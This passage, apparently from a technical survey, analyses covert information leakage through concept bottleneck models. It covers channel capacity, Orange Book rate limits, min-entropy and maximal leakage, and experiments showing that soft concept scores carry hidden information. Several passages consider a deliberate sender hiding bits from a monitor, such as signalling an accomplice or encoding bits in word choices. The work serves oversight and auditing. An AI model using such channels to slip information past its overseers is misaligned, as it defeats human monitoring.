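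The bird encoder has no such randomness, so each of its errors reveals something about the photograph, even if only that the light was poor. Its leakage is still probably below 21.8 bits, because a hidden wing can cause errors in several wing concepts at once, and errors that occur together can distinguish fewer photographs than independent ones. The error rate doesn't show how large this effect is or whether the predictor uses the information.

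The bound applies only to hard concepts. With graded scores, 0.83 and 0.85 both count as a correct "yes", so the encoder can vary the score without making an error. A text bottleneck has no list of true values to check against, so its covert capacity depends on how many different texts the monitor would accept for the same input. If each of 20 sentences had two equally acceptable wordings, the choice of wordings could carry 20 bits.

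### Bits per second

An overseer also needs to know how quickly information can leak. Millen illustrates this with a machine that has a single state, 0 or 1, and three users. Any input from any user flips the state. One user tries to send a message by flipping the state or leaving it alone, and another reads the result. Millen calls the period up to each reading a trial. If the third user does nothing, the channel carries one bit per trial. If the third user flips the state an odd number of times with probability *q*, the capacity is 1 − *H*(*q*), which falls to zero when *q* is one half. The capacity therefore depends on a user who takes no part in the communication.

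The rate per second depends on how often the receiver reads the state. If the readings are rare, each may carry a full bit, but the rate stays close to zero. If they are very frequent, the sender often has no time to act between them.

Some signals also take longer to send than others. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the formula for such channels:

*C*ₜ = max *I*(*X*;*Y*) / *E*(*T*),

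where *E*(*T*) is the average time per signal and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing signals. Suppose a noiseless channel has one signal that takes 1 second and another that takes 2. A sender that uses both equally often passes 1 bit every 1.5 seconds, or 0.667 bits per second. Using the short signal about 62% of the time raises the rate to 0.694, which is the capacity. Text bottlenecks work in a similar way, because a short text takes less time to write than a long one.

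The best-known limits on such rates come from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book. In its guideline on covert channels, the department considered rates above 100 bits per second high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It argued that a computer could hardly be called secure if it leaked data as fast as an ordinary device printed it. The department considered channels with a maximum rate below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, since removing them could be costly. It also recommended that, where possible, systems be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

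In a later manual from the US National Computer Security Center, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, Gligor (1993) writes that no specific policy justifies the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second, and that the right limits depend on what a system protects. One of his examples is a system that holds up to 10,000 secret satellite images of about 2 million bits each. Even a channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak only about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and auditors would probably notice if it were used for that long. Another system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay valid for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, which is slow enough that a key expires before it has leaked completely.

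Analysts still use this kind of measure. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a study of how to contain systems whose connections change, reports its results in bits per period across a boundary.

By the Orange Book's standards, the ceilings for concept bottlenecks are high. A bird classifier with a ceiling of 21.8 bits per photograph exceeds 100 bits per second once it handles five photographs a second. To stay below 1 bit per second, it would have to wait 22 seconds between photographs. A full-length text, with a ceiling of 8,300 bits, would need a wait of more than two hours. The comparison is stricter for the text, because its ceiling includes everything the text is supposed to convey, while the classifier's 21.8 bits exclude the true concepts.

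### How small leaks add up

A channel may carry less than one bit per use. Hélouët and Roumy describe a sender with three possible actions. After each action, the receiver can rule out one that the sender did not take, but cannot tell which of the remaining two the sender took. This channel carries log₂ 3 − log₂ 2 ≈ 0.585 bits per use. An earlier definition of covert channels excluded such cases because it required the sender's choices to have completely different effects.

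A channel used *n* times carries at most *n* times its capacity if each use is independent of the ones before. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* uses this standard theorem to estimate how many messages a thief needs. At 0.2 bits per message, a 128-bit key takes at least 640 messages. The limit for hard concepts also adds up across photographs, even if the encoder coordinates its errors between them. At 21.8 bits per photograph, the 11,788 photographs in the CUB dataset can carry at most about 32 kilobytes.

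Repetition can also make a leak more reliable. The three-concept sender lets the receiver tell sea from land with 65% accuracy from one message. Suppose the receiver gets ten messages about ten photographs from the same place, with independent errors. Each message has a 30% chance of containing exactly one error if the place is land, and no chance if it is sea. Over land, the chance that none of the ten messages contains exactly one error is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. A receiver that guesses "land" if it sees at least one such message, and "sea" otherwise, is right 98.6% of the time, so it gets almost all of the one-bit secret.

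Leaks add up across slots as well as over time. In the bird model, an auditor who examined each of the 112 concepts separately might dismiss a leak of 0.194 bits per concept as negligible. Gligor notes that parallel channels increase the total rate, but that the Orange Book does not require analysts to combine them. Measuring concepts separately can even miss a leak completely, as it would with the three-concept sender.

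### A short message through a channel of zero capacity

Capacity is a long-run average, so a channel that works only briefly can have a capacity of zero. Moskowitz and Kang construct a noiseless example. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock to send, and each further bit takes twice as long as the one before, so *n* bits take 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The average rate, *n*/(2ⁿ − 1), approaches zero as *n* grows, so the capacity is zero. Yet the sender can pass 4 bits without error in 15 ticks, while a 20-bit message would take over a million. The capacity is therefore a fair measure for long files but misleading for short messages. Another of their channels delivers 100 bits in the first tick but also has zero capacity, because it delivers only noise afterwards.

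Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. The system's designer decides what is tolerable based on the message's length in bits, the time it takes to get through, and how accurately it arrives (its fidelity). A 10-bit message might be harmless if it takes a week and dangerous if it takes a second. The limits can be stricter for more sensitive secrets. They do not propose values for these limits, which would have to come from an analysis like Gligor's of what an attacker could do with the message.

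The accuracy bound has the same weakness, because the error rate is an average over many photographs. Suppose an encoder gets half of its concepts wrong on one photograph in 10,000. This raises the average error by only 0.005 percentage points, which no ordinary test would detect. But on that photograph the encoder can send any of the 2¹¹² possible messages, so it can pass 112 bits. The average over all 10,000 photographs is about 0.01 bits per photograph.

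A deliberate sender might need even less, since one bit is enough to tell an accomplice to start a plan they already share. For such short secrets, measuring how much a message improves the receiver's chance of guessing the secret in one try can be more useful than counting bits.

### Interference without a usable channel

Real encoders almost always break the paired-input rule to some degree, but a violation can be used to send a message only if the sender can control what gets through and the receiver knows how to read it. Hélouët and Roumy argue that interference and covert channels can each occur without the other.

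In one of their examples, a user can act only once, and this action allows a second user to start working. The second user learns that the first has acted, which counts as interference, but the first can't send anything more. In another, a third user makes a series of choices that affect what the other two do. Each of the two can infer almost exactly what the other did, learning an average of a third of a bit per step, but neither can send a message because neither decides anything. An encoder that makes more mistakes when the background is sea is similar, because the background influences its errors and the encoder doesn't choose them.

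They also describe a system that passes a common noninterference test but contains a covert channel. The sender chooses between two actions, and each leads to a different event that the receiver can see. But either event could also happen if the sender did nothing. The test compares only which events are possible with and without the sender, so it finds no difference. The paired-input rule would expose this channel because it compares how often each message appears.

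Millen proves that if one user does not interfere with another, no information passes from the first to the second, provided that the first user's inputs are independent of everyone else's. The converse is false. In the flipping machine, when the third user flips the state at random, the sender still interferes by changing the state with every input, but the receiver learns nothing. If the receiver finds out what the third user did, the full bit comes through again. Noninterference is stricter than zero capacity because it rules out this possibility. A bottleneck designer who relies on random noise to hide a leak has to make sure that the receiver cannot predict the noise.

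In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Millen said that noninterference rules out leaking even a fraction of a bit, whereas the practical question is whether someone can set up a channel that works repeatedly. Hélouët and Roumy likewise reserve the term "covert channel" for one that can carry messages of any length. This test makes sense for someone guarding large files, but it would miss the 4 bits that Moskowitz and Kang's sender delivers in 15 ticks.

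Recurrence is rarely an obstacle in a concept bottleneck, because the model sends a new message for every input. Control is less certain because the bird encoder has no intent, but joint training can partly substitute for a sender and receiver agreeing on a code.

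## What the leaked bits are worth to the receiver

The number of leaked bits does not show how much a receiver can do with them. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, demonstrated this with two short programs and proposed measuring a leak by how much it improves an observer's chance of guessing the secret. Later researchers extended the idea to observers with other aims, and it can be adapted to a concept bottleneck.

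### Two programs with similar leaks

Suppose the secret is a random 64-bit key. An all-or-nothing program prints the entire key when the key is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints "1". A last-digits program always prints the last 9 bits of the key.

Both programs are deterministic, so the mutual information between key and output equals the entropy of the output. The last-digits program prints one of 512 equally likely values, so its output has 9 bits of entropy. The all-or-nothing program prints "1" with probability 7/8 and each of the 2⁶¹ multiples of 8 with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so its output has ⅞ log₂(8/7) + ⅛ × 64 ≈ 8.17 bits.

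By mutual information, the last-digits program is slightly worse. But it leaves 55 bits of the key unknown, so an observer's single guess has a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance of being right. The all-or-nothing program reveals the whole key in one run out of eight. Mutual information averages those runs with the many in which almost nothing leaks.

### The chance of a correct guess

Smith's measure starts from a *channel matrix* *C*, a table with a row for each possible secret *x* and a column for each possible message *y*. The entry *C*(*x*,*y*) is the probability of message *y* when the secret is *x*. The receiver also has a *prior* π, the probability of each secret before any message arrives.

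Without a message, the receiver does best to guess the most probable secret. The chance that this guess is right is the *prior vulnerability*, *V*(π) = max π(*x*). With a message, the receiver picks the secret that best fits both the message and the prior. The average chance of success is then the *posterior vulnerability*:

*V*(π,*C*) = Σ_*y* max_*x* π(*x*) *C*(*x*,*y*).

*Min-entropy leakage* is log₂ of the ratio *V*(π,*C*) / *V*(π). One bit of leakage means that the message doubles the chance of a correct guess. If all secrets are equally likely and the sender does not use randomness, the leakage is log₂ of the number of different possible messages. The all-or-nothing program has 2⁶¹ + 1 possible outputs, so it leaks about 61 bits, while the last-digits program leaks 9.

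Min-entropy leakage can exceed Shannon capacity even in a single noisy concept slot. Suppose a sender uses the "black wing" slot to pass one hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and noise flips the slot 10% of the time. Seeing the slot raises the receiver's chance of guessing the bit from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.848 bits. The Shannon capacity is 1 − *H*(0.1) ≈ 0.531 bits.

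| Channel | Mutual information | Chance before | Chance after | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing program | 8.17 bits | 1 in 2⁶⁴ | 1 in 8 | 61 bits |
| Last-digits program | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁶⁴ | 1 in 2⁵⁵ | 9 bits |
| Concept bit flipped 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 50% | 90% | 0.85 bits |
| Three-concept sender (sea or land) | 0.21 bits | 50% | 65% | 0.38 bits |

Shannon capacity is lower than min-entropy leakage for the noisy slot because it counts only what a sender can deliver reliably, with suitable coding over many uses. A receiver who acts on a single message may need only a good guess. The ratio of leakage to capacity grows as the noise increases. If noise flips the slot 45% of the time, the capacity falls to 0.007 bits, but the receiver still guesses right 55% of the time, so the min-entropy leakage is 0.138 bits. *An Operational Approach to Information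 Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) uses this kind of channel to prove that no fixed multiple of the mutual information is an upper bound on the improvement in guessing.

### When a partial guess is enough

Min-entropy leakage measures how much the output helps a receiver who wants the exact secret and has one try. Smith acknowledged that this measure can hide important differences between programs. A program that always prints all of the key except its last 3 bits has 2⁶¹ possible outputs, so it leaks 61 bits, almost exactly as much as the all-or-nothing program. A thief with eight tries would always get the key from this program, but would get it from the all-or-nothing program only about one time in eight. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be more dangerous, because the thief can tell when it has printed the real key and can wait until then to guess.

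The min-entropy measure can also miss a leak entirely. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 7% of those who do not. One person in 125 has the disease, so "no cancer" is still the more probable answer after a positive result. The best guess never changes, so the min-entropy leakage is zero, even though a patient would want to know the result.

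*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) handles such cases with a *gain function*, which assigns a value *g*(*w*,*x*) between 0 and 1 to guessing *w* when the secret is *x*. The function can reward a guess that is close to the secret, partly right or right about one of its properties, or it can reward finding the secret within a set number of tries. If a receiver wants to know where someone photographed a bird, the function might give 1 for the right beach, 0.5 for the right stretch of coast and 0 for anywhere else.

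The receiver now chooses the guess with the highest expected gain. Before the message this is worth

*V*_g(π) = max_*w* Σ_*x* π(*x*) *g*(*w*,*x*),

and after it the average is

*V*_g(π,*C*) = Σ_*y* max_*w* Σ_*x* π(*x*) *C*(*x*,*y*) *g*(*w*,*x*).

The leakage is again log₂ of the ratio. If *g* is 1 for the exact secret and 0 otherwise, this is min-entropy leakage.

### A limit for every receiver

An overseer rarely knows the receiver's gain function. The bird model's predictor is meant to predict the species, but someone may later retrain it for another purpose, and an accomplice is unlikely to reveal its goal. The overseer may not know the prior either, but one number covers all of these cases.

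The *min-capacity* of a channel is its highest min-entropy leakage over all priors. The maximum occurs when all secrets are equally likely, and it equals

log₂ Σ_*y* max_*x* *C*(*x*,*y*).

To calculate it, one adds up the largest entry from each column of the matrix and takes the base-2 logarithm. For the flipped concept bit, these entries are 0.9 and 0.9, which gives log₂ 1.8 again. For the cancer test, they are 0.90 and 0.93, which gives log₂ 1.83 ≈ 0.87 bits.

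The theorem is that min-capacity limits the leakage for every prior and every gain function without negative values. Its discoverers call it the "Miracle Theorem", but the proof is short. In the formula for *V*_g(π,*C*), replace each entry *C*(*x*,*y*) with the largest entry in its column. Since no gain is negative, this can only increase the total. The replacement no longer depends on *x*, so it can move outside the inner sum:

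*V*_g(π,*C*) ≤ Σ_*y* [max_*x* *C*(*x*,*y*)] × max_*w* Σ_*x* π(*x*) *g*(*w*,*x*) = [Σ_*y* max_*x* *C*(*x*,*y*)] × *V*_g(π).

The message therefore multiplies the receiver's expected gain by at most the sum of the column maxima, whatever the receiver wants. For example, if the noisy concept slot is the only channel, the message can raise a receiver's chance of achieving some aim from one in a million to at most 1.8 in a million.

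For any prior that gives every secret a nonzero probability, there is also a gain function that reaches the limit exactly. It gives correct guesses more value for rarer secrets. In the cancer example, it makes finding a case worth 124 times as much as correctly ruling one out. The test then multiplies the expected gain by 1.83, although it never changes the most probable diagnosis.

The theorem fails when gains can be negative. Suppose the receiver of the flipped bit wins 1 for a correct guess and loses 0.9 for a wrong one. The expected gain rises from 0.05 to 0.81, a factor of about 16, far above the limit of 1.8. Adding 0.9 to every gain removes the negative values and brings the factor down to 1.8. The overseer can always shift the gains this way, but the limit then applies only to the shifted gains. The actual profits of a receiver who started close to breaking even may still grow by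 a larger factor.

Issa and colleagues derived the same formula in a different way and call the quantity *maximal leakage*. They assume that the adversary wants to guess some property of the secret, possibly one that the secret only partly determines, and that the designer does not know which property. The limit stays the same if the adversary makes several guesses or chooses what to guess after seeing the message. It also implies that a leak of ℓ bits can raise the chance of guessing any such property by at most 1 − 2^(−ℓ). For the flipped concept bit, the maximum increase is 44 percentage points.

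The receiver may also know facts that connect the message to another subject. In a standard example from privacy research, someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can learn his height from statistics about Lithuania. Alvim and colleagues (2014) prove that such background knowledge cannot raise the leakage about the other subject above the channel's capacity. An overseer of a bird classifier therefore doesn't need to list everything a beach in the background might reveal about the photographer.

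Because all these measures are ratios, they can exaggerate a small threat. If a message raises the chance of guessing a secret from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, it leaks 300 bits, but the secret is still safe. Ratios can also understate a serious threat. Suppose a database holds a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users, and one user's password leaks. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. For an attacker who needs only one working password, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both are leaks of 10 bits. Alvim and colleagues (2014) therefore also study the difference between the values before and after the leak, which is more useful when the gains represent money.

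### Leaving out the permitted release

Min-capacity, applied directly to a concept bottleneck, counts permitted information as a leak. Even an encoder that always sent the true concepts could appear to leak the 7.64 bits that identify a species. Smith noticed the same problem in elections, where individual votes are secret but officials must publish the tally. He suggested measuring what the output reveals to someone who already has the permitted information.

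Issa and colleagues give a formula for this, which they call conditional maximal leakage. With the true concepts *c*(*x*) as the permitted information and *b* as the message, it becomes

*L*(*x*→*b*|*c*) = log₂ max_*c* Σ_*b* max_{*x*: *c*(*x*)=*c*} *P*(*b*|*x*).

To apply it, an overseer would:

1. choose one combination of true concepts and keep only the inputs that have it;
2. write the message probabilities for each of these inputs as a row of a matrix;
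3. add up the largest entry in each column;
4. repeat this for every combination, and take the logarithm of the highest sum.

The result is zero exactly when the encoder obeys the paired-input rule. It is never lower than *I*(*x*;*b*|*c*), the average leakage beyond the concepts.

In the three-concept example, the sender's photographs over the sea and over land have the same true concepts, 1 0 1. The largest entries for its five messages are 90%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%, which sum to 1.3, so the leakage for this combination is log₂ 1.3 ≈ 0.38 bits. Whatever its aim, a receiver can use one such message to increase its expected gain by at most 30% over what it could achieve from the true concepts alone.

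Conditional maximal leakage also captures rare signals that an average would hide. Suppose 10,000 equally common photographs share the same concepts, and the encoder sends the correct message for all but one, where it gets a single concept wrong. The average leakage is about 0.0015 bits per photograph, but the conditional maximal leakage is 1 bit, because two different messages are possible. For an accomplice who is waiting for that one photograph and would lose a great deal by missing it, 1 bit is the more realistic figure. But the measure would also be 1 bit if the wrong concept were an unintentional error on a blurred picture.

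### Many messages about the same secret

If messages are independent once the secret is fixed, a series of them leaks at most the sum of their individual leakages. Two messages from the three-concept sender, about two photographs from the same place, leak at most 2 × 0.38 = 0.76 bits about whether the place is sea or land. They actually leak 0.59 bits, since the receiver's chance of guessing right rises to 75.5%. For ten messages the sum is 3.8 bits, but no series can leak more than one bit about a choice between two places.

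The more the messages overlap, the looser the sum is. Smith compares testing a password with testing whether an unknown number is larger than some value. Each test has two outcomes, so a single test leaks 1 bit. Twenty password tests can separate the possible passwords into only 21 groups, so together they leak 4.4 bits, while 20 well-chosen size comparisons separate the numbers into over a million groups and leak the full 20 bits.

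Adding up the leakage of small parts lets an analyst of a large system avoid computing the matrix for the whole, whose size grows exponentially with the number of parts. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) derives limits on a system's total leakage from the leakage of its parts, both when the parts receive the same input and when they receive different ones. The paper assumes that once the inputs are fixed, the output of one part does not affect the output of another.

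The slots of a bottleneck can violate this assumption. No slot of the three-concept sender leaks anything on its own, so adding up the leaks from each slot would give a limit of zero, even though the whole message leaks 0.38 bits.

If the first output leaks at most *k*₁ bits, and the second leaks at most *k*₂ bits whatever the first output was, together they leak at most *k*₁ + *k*₂ bits, even if the second depends on the first. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) and *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) both prove this.

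For the three-concept sender, the wing slot leaks nothing. If the wing is wrong, the beak slot reveals the background completely, which is 1 bit, because the beak is then also wrong over the sea and always right over land. The tail slot adds at most 0.17 bits, so the limit for the message is 1.17 bits, which is valid but three times the true value. The same rule would apply word by word to a text bottleneck if an overseer could limit what each word reveals after every possible beginning of the text.

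### What an overseer can calculate

Nobody can write down the matrix of a large neural network. For the bird model with hard concepts, the matrix would have 2¹¹² columns and a row for every possible photograph. Estimating the leakage from samples is also impractical. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to *N* / (θ ln *N*), where *N* is the number of possible messages and θ is the probability of the rarest input. With 22 concepts and a rarest photograph that makes up one in 10,000 inputs, that is almost 3 billion samples, ignoring constant factors. If inputs can be arbitrarily rare, no fixed number of samples is enough.

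Tests on selected inputs can still give a lower limit on the leakage. Adding rows to the matrix can raise the largest entry in a column but never reduce it, so a leak between two photographs with the same concepts remains a leak however many other photographs the overseer tests. An upper limit has to come from the design, usually from a count of the messages it allows.

A low average error rate does not help for this purpose, because an encoder with 112 hard concepts might still send any possible message on rare photographs. Its maximal leakage could therefore be as high as 112 bits. A guarantee that the encoder never gets more than three concepts wrong on a photograph would leave only 234,249 possible messages for each combination of true concepts, or 17.8 bits. But an overseer could enforce that guarantee only by knowing the true concepts of every photograph.

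Leakage through graded scores is harder to limit. Issa and colleagues show that if a score can be any number, adding independent, continuous noise leaves the maximal leakage infinite, however strong the noise is, so the range of the scores has to be restricted as well. For example, a score between 0 and 1 with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1 leaks at most 2.3 bits.

Even a correct limit on the leak may be too loose to be reassuring. A leak of 17.8 bits could make a receiver certain of a fact they previously had a 1 in 234,249 chance of guessing, so the limit doesn't protect a photograph's background or the identity of its owner. It does protect a random 64-bit key if only one message is sent, because the receiver's chance of guessing the key is then at most 1 in 79 trillion. After four messages, the limit exceeds 64 bits and no longer protects the key. A text of 500 tokens,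 with a ceiling of 8,300 bits, could contain the key many times over.

This looseness comes partly from allowing for every possible receiver, including one with unlimited computing power that knows the sender's code perfectly. An actual label predictor, particularly a single linear layer, may be able to use only a small part of the information in the scores.

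## Leakage through graded concept scores

In practice, predictors trained on graded scores use much of this information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) described how it gets into the scores in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The mechanism works even when the concepts are unrelated to the task.

### How a score records a position

A typical encoder works in two stages. A neural network first turns the photograph *x* into a list of numbers, *h*(*x*), that summarises its content. For each concept *j*, the encoder then computes a weighted sum of these numbers,

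*s*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ · *h*(*x*) + *b*ⱼ,

and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula *ĉ*ⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*ⱼ)). A positive total gives a score above 0.5, which counts as a yes.

One can picture *h*(*x*) as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the weights *w*ⱼ as a direction in that space. The total *s*ⱼ measures how far the point lies along this direction. The points with a total of zero form a flat boundary between yes and no. Extra information reaches the receiver as follows:

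1. A hard concept shows only which side of the boundary the photograph is on, but a soft score also shows how far away the boundary is. The receiver can undo the squeezing, so scores of 0.83 and 0.85 reveal totals of 1.59 and 1.73.
2. A second concept has its own direction, so its score gives a second coordinate. Suppose *h*(*x*) consists of two numbers, *u* and *v*, and the totals are *u* + *v* for "black wing" and *u* − *v* for "curved beak". Two hard concepts place the photograph in one of four regions. Two exact scores give *u* and *v* themselves, because half the sum of the totals is *u* and half the difference is *v*.
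3. The predictor can then use *u* and *v* for any purpose, including one that has nothing to do with wings or beaks.

*k* scores fix *k* coordinates, as long as none of the directions is a linear combination of the others. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) trains bird models on ResNet-18, a standard network that summarises a photograph in 512 numbers. The 112 concept scores therefore record 112 coordinates of a 512-dimensional space. With 512 concepts, they could record the whole summary.

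Better calibration does not remove this information. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 60% of the photographs that score 0.6 show the concept. Such a score may still be 0.95 for a sharp photograph of a crow and 0.6 for a blurred one, so the score reveals the blur. Because the totals vary smoothly with the image, an encoder without randomness will almost never satisfy the paired-input rule.

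The training method affects how much of the information in the concept scores the predictor uses. An independently trained predictor never learns what the decimals mean, while a sequentially trained one can learn any pattern in them. Joint training also lets the encoder adjust its directions to improve task performance.

### One concept that nearly replaced ten

The first clear evidence concerned joint training. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, returned to the knee x-rays of Koh and colleagues and trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared each model with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. The figures are typical errors in the arthritis grade, so lower is better:

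| Source of the prediction | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With a single concept, the joint model predicted the grade much better than the true value of that concept allowed, and almost as well as with all ten. This is probably because the grade is a single number from 0 to 3, so one graded score can carry both a rough indication of its concept and an estimate of the grade.

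Sequential training probably leaked too, though far less than joint training. In Margeloiu and colleagues' results, the sequential model had a lower error than the true value for nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, and tied on the tenth. Results varied by less than 0.01 between training runs, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The researchers, however, concluded that the sequential and independent models performed much like the true concepts, which would be expected because their encoders never see the grade during training.

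Margeloiu and colleagues also applied saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score, to the bird models. The score for "wing pattern" responded to the whole bird in both the joint and the independent model. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, the maps may be unreliable for such models, and because the CUB labels let an encoder predict the wing pattern correctly by recognising the species.

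### Concepts that have nothing to do with the task

Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that sequential training can leak a lot of information. They took a subset of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with equal numbers of odd and even digits but no fours or fives. Their two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", so the correct value for both was always no. The encoder learned these concepts without being told which digits were even. A second network, trained to tell odd from even using only the two concept scores, was right 69% of the time.

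The true concepts were constant and contained no information, so all of the improvement over 50% accuracy was leakage. A predictor needs at least 1 − *H*(0.31) ≈ 0.11 bits per image to reach 69% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no question. The predictor's chance of being right rose by a factor of 1.38, which is a min-entropy leakage of 0.46 bits about this question.

Mahinpei and colleagues computed the direction along which the images differ most. As the geometry predicts, an image's position along this direction correlated with its concept scores, at −0.72 for the "four" score and −0.67 for the "five" score. Position alone was enough to distinguish odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

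Fours and fives do share strokes with other digits, so the concepts could have been relevant in some indirect way. To rule this out, Mahinpei and colleagues replaced them with meaningless ones. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and labelled every image on one side of a boundary as having the "concept". The task was again to tell odd from even, this time among the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. The results are averages over ten runs:

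| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 points |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 points |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 points |

The hard concepts here are the true values, so their accuracy reflects the permitted release. Even without leakage, a long list of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a lot about an image. The leakage is the gap between soft and hard accuracy, which grows with every increase in the number of concepts. Between 50 and 100 concepts, hard accuracy barely rises, while soft accuracy gets closer to the 99% that a network achieves from the pixels.

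This means an overseer cannot safely infer from a model's accuracy that the concepts in its bottleneck are good predictors. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that a score for "increased tremors" may help a model diagnose Parkinson's disease accurately even if tremors themselves are not a good sign of the disease.

### When a concept is missing

Leakage can also supply information about a concept the designer left out. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers for each example and defined three concepts, each indicating whether one of the numbers was positive. The task was to decide whether at least two of the numbers were positive. The bottleneck included only the first two concepts.

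The true values of two concepts determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise, a predictor given only those values must guess, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%. The jointly trained models exceeded 90% unless the weight on concept accuracy was very high, because each of the two scores also contained information about the missing concept. Either score correctly ranked a random example with the missing concept against one without it about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a score containing no information about that concept.

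Even when all three concepts had slots, each score carried some information about the other two, ranking examples of them correctly 63 to 67% of the time. This mixing was unnecessary, but training did not penalise it.

How much information a predictor can extract also depends on the form of the scores. In a third dataset, with three concepts that never occur together, the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy on the task. A sequential model reached 95.9% when it passed the raw totals to the predictor, and 89.5% when it first squeezed them into scores between 0 and 1. Squeezing is reversible apart from rounding, so the drop probably means that the information was harder for the predictor to use.

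### Soft and hard concepts on photographs

The benefit of soft concepts can look small on photographs. Park trained both kinds of model jointly on CUB and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 60,000 tiny images each, with 10 and 100 classes. The concepts for the CIFAR images came from a language model, and each image's concept labels came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

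| Dataset | Number of concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 143 | 69.6% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 892 | 39.3% | 38.0% |

These differences do not show that soft scores leak little. Park's hard model draws yes-or-no values at random according to the encoder's probabilities, makes a prediction from each draw, and averages the predictions. The average depends on the exact probabilities, so some graded information still affects the output. Joint training also shapes both encoders to suit the task, so the hard model may have learned to put extra information into its yes-or-no values.

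A cleaner comparison keeps the encoder fixed. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* trains one small classifier on a model's graded scores and another on rounded versions of the same scores. It calls the difference in their accuracy the encoding gap. The gap isolates what rounding removes, but it misses information that survives rounding, such as a pattern in which concepts the model gets wrong.

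### Leakage about the answer

More formal measures compare the scores with the true concepts. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

*I*(*y*;*ĉ*|*c*) = *H*(*y*|*c*) − *H*(*y*|*ĉ*,*c*),

where *y* is the correct answer, *ĉ* the soft concepts and *c* the hard ones. This is the amount by which the scores reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the hard concepts.

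They estimate leakage with decision trees. A first tree learns to predict the answer by asking yes-or-no questions about the true concepts, until further questions don't help or the groups become too small. A second tree may split the examples in each final group by a concept score. Suppose a group contains 50 crows and 50 ravens, all with black wings, so the uncertainty about the species is 1 bit. If a split at a wing score of 0.84 puts 45 crows and 5 ravens on one side and 5 crows and 45 ravens on the other, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the wing score leaks 0.53 bits in this group.

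This method shows an overseer which decisions depend on leaked information, and at what threshold. But the tree is fitted with the threshold that works best on its sample, so a small group can show some leakage by chance. Each split also uses only one score, so it may miss information that only a combination of scores reveals.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the same quantity with two classifiers. The first predicts the answer from the true concepts alone, and the second from the true concepts and the scores. The estimated leakage is the second classifier's average gain over the first in the log-probability of the correct answer. Because the second classifier receives all the scores at once, it can detect information carried by combinations of scores.

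The experiments mainly used artificial data, where the amount of leakage could be controlled. The estimates fell as the true leakage fell in nearly all set-ups. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the steadiest estimates. A few estimates were negative, although the true leakage can't be. An imperfect classifier overestimates the remaining uncertainty, and the difference can fall below zero if the classifier with the scores does so by more than the other classifier. The experiments therefore support using the method to rank models, but don't establish that its figures are accurate in bits.

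The estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200, whereas Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage grew with the number of random concepts. The two results are compatible. Extra scores provide more room for hidden information, but adding true concepts may also leave less information about the answer to leak.

Both methods count only leaked information about the answer. The scores depend on the answer only through the input, so by the data-processing inequality

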